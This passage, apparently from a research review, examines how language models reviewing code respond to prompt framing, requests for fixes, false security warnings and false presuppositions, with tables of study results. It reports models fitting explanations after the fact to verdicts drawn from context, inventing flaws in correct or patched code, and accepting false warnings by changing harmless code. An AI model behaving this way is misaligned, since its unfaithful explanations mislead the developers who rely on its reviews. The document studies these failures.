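One of the five involves code that loads saved machine-learning models. The code asserts that certain attribute names are unique but never validates them, so a file with duplicate names crashes the program. Under the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 called the code safe because it "Uses pointers to stable elements". With the engineer's name in the prompt, it reported "Stores pointers to loop variable; potential dangling pointer" (a pointer to memory that may no longer be valid). The explanations contradict each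 other about the same pointers, and the second describes a flaw that isn't there. Neither mentions the duplicate names.

Shahriar and colleagues interpret such cases as post-hoc justification of a verdict taken from the context. The example fits that interpretation well, since the code did not change between the two accounts. But with only nine cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong explanations runs from about 21% to 86%.

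Five wrong out of nine is also within the 46% to 71% range that Alexopoulos and colleagues found under a neutral prompt, although their models and files were different. The nine functions were probably harder than average, since GPT-5.2 had already cleared each of them twice. Some of the verdicts might have changed on a second run of the same prompt. The ten-word limit on explanations makes it hard to tell a bad analysis from a good one that was badly shortened.

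To show that the framing caused a rationalization, a study would need to test each function several times under each framing. It could then compare explanations for verdicts that changed when the framing changed with explanations for verdicts that changed by chance between runs under the same framing. If the first group named the wrong flaw more often on equally difficult functions, the framing would be the likely cause. None of these three checks includes that comparison.

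### Asking for a bug in correct code

A more direct test is to give models correct code and ask for an explanation of what is wrong with it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, did something close to this for ordinary programming tasks. Models judged whether a program met its written requirement, and the prompts asked for a verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix if the answer was no. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks:

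| | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when the prompt also asked for a fix. The models also accepted fewer buggy ones, so at least part of the change is a lower threshold for rejecting any program. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation came too late to influence it. The request itself must have made rejection more likely, perhaps because asking for a fix implies that something needs fixing.

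The explanations for these wrong rejections were mostly claims that the program behaved incorrectly. Jin and Chen classified 4,190 of them from all their benchmarks. Nearly half (48.2%) were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would demonstrate it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the task never stated, and 13.2% were claims of a boundary error where the boundary was correct. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Because the programs were reference solutions to small, well-defined tasks, these claims are less likely than alerts on patched files to refer to some other real bug.

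Putting the analysis before the verdict seems to help. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), the model rejected correct code less often when the prompt made it list what the code had to do and check each item before deciding.

*SecReason* (2026) tested how models respond to false security warnings while writing code. It weakened a security scanner's rules so that the scanner raised alarms on 15 tasks with no vulnerability. When a warning interrupted the model mid-reasoning, the model explicitly refuted it in 45% of cases and carried on without addressing it in 17%. In a separate set of 92 warnings, the model accepted the false claim 75% of the time and tried to remove harmless code. Reasoning can therefore lead a model to reject a false claim about security, but the model often tries to change its code to fit the claim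 instead.

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they tell a model that patched code has a bug, vary its reasoning budget and check the resulting explanations. Pinzger and colleagues come closest, because they give their second agent a list of suspected statements with reasons, many of them false, and it has to decide which suspicions to confirm. Another model, Sonnet 5.5, judged whether each explanation matched the real flaw.

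| | Vulnerable functions flagged | Real flaw found and explained | Patched functions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, medium effort | 89% | 66% | 52% |
| Opus 5.5, highest effort | 94% | 73% | 54% |

More reasoning helped Opus find and explain more real flaws when it had the same suspicions to investigate. It did not make Opus better at rejecting suspicions about patched functions, where the 2-point rise is within the noise. Among the vulnerable functions Opus flagged, the share in which it failed to correctly locate and explain a flaw fell slightly, from about 26% to 22%.

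Reasoning helped Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, in a different way. The model found and explained the real flaw in almost the same number of functions with reasoning off (51) and at medium effort (52), but the published precision implies that reasoning cut its wrong confirmations in vulnerable functions from about 186 to 120. Both results suggest that reasoning was used to check the code rather than to fit an explanation to the verdict, although the prompt encouraged checking by requiring evidence for every verdict and allowing "uncertain" as an answer.

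More reasoning also made GPT-5.5 less likely to name files as vulnerable when it searched whole repositories. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a weakness class and a repository in which developers had already fixed a flaw of that class. GPT-5.5 was scored correct for naming no file in 19.2% of 500 repositories at its default effort and in 27.9% at the highest. Even at the highest effort, it named at least one file in nearly three quarters of them. Some of the gain may not reflect better judgment, because an agent that ran out of steps before answering also counted as correct. The repositories could also contain other flaws of the same class.

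Larger models were not clearly more likely to avoid naming a file in patched repositories. Among Qwen3.5 models, the one with 9 billion parameters named no file in 81% of these repositories, compared with 75% for those with 27 and 122 billion. Training models to locate vulnerabilities had a much larger effect than size. Three small Antares models trained for this task named no file in at most 4% of the patched repositories.

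Outside code, researchers have varied both the strength of a false presupposition and the reasoning budget. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) reports how accurately models handled false claims as the question took the claim more and more for granted:

| | Weakest presupposition | Strongest presupposition | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, reasoning off | 72.7% | 15.5% | 57.2 |
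| GPT-OSS 20B, low | 78.3% | 26.0% | 52.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium | 78.8% | 29.6% | 49.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 74.7% | 36.5% | 38.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 80.0% | 55.2% | 24.8 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning off | 73.2% | 46.5% | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning on | 78.9% | 52.9% | 26.0 |

Reasoning raised accuracy at both extremes of presupposition strength for all three models. But it reduced the accuracy lost to a strong presupposition much more for Qwen3 8B than for Qwen3 32B, whose loss hardly changed. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B was no more accurate than Qwen3 8B under the strongest presupposition. Models answering these questions rely largely on remembered facts, whereas a model judging code can often check a claim against the code itself.
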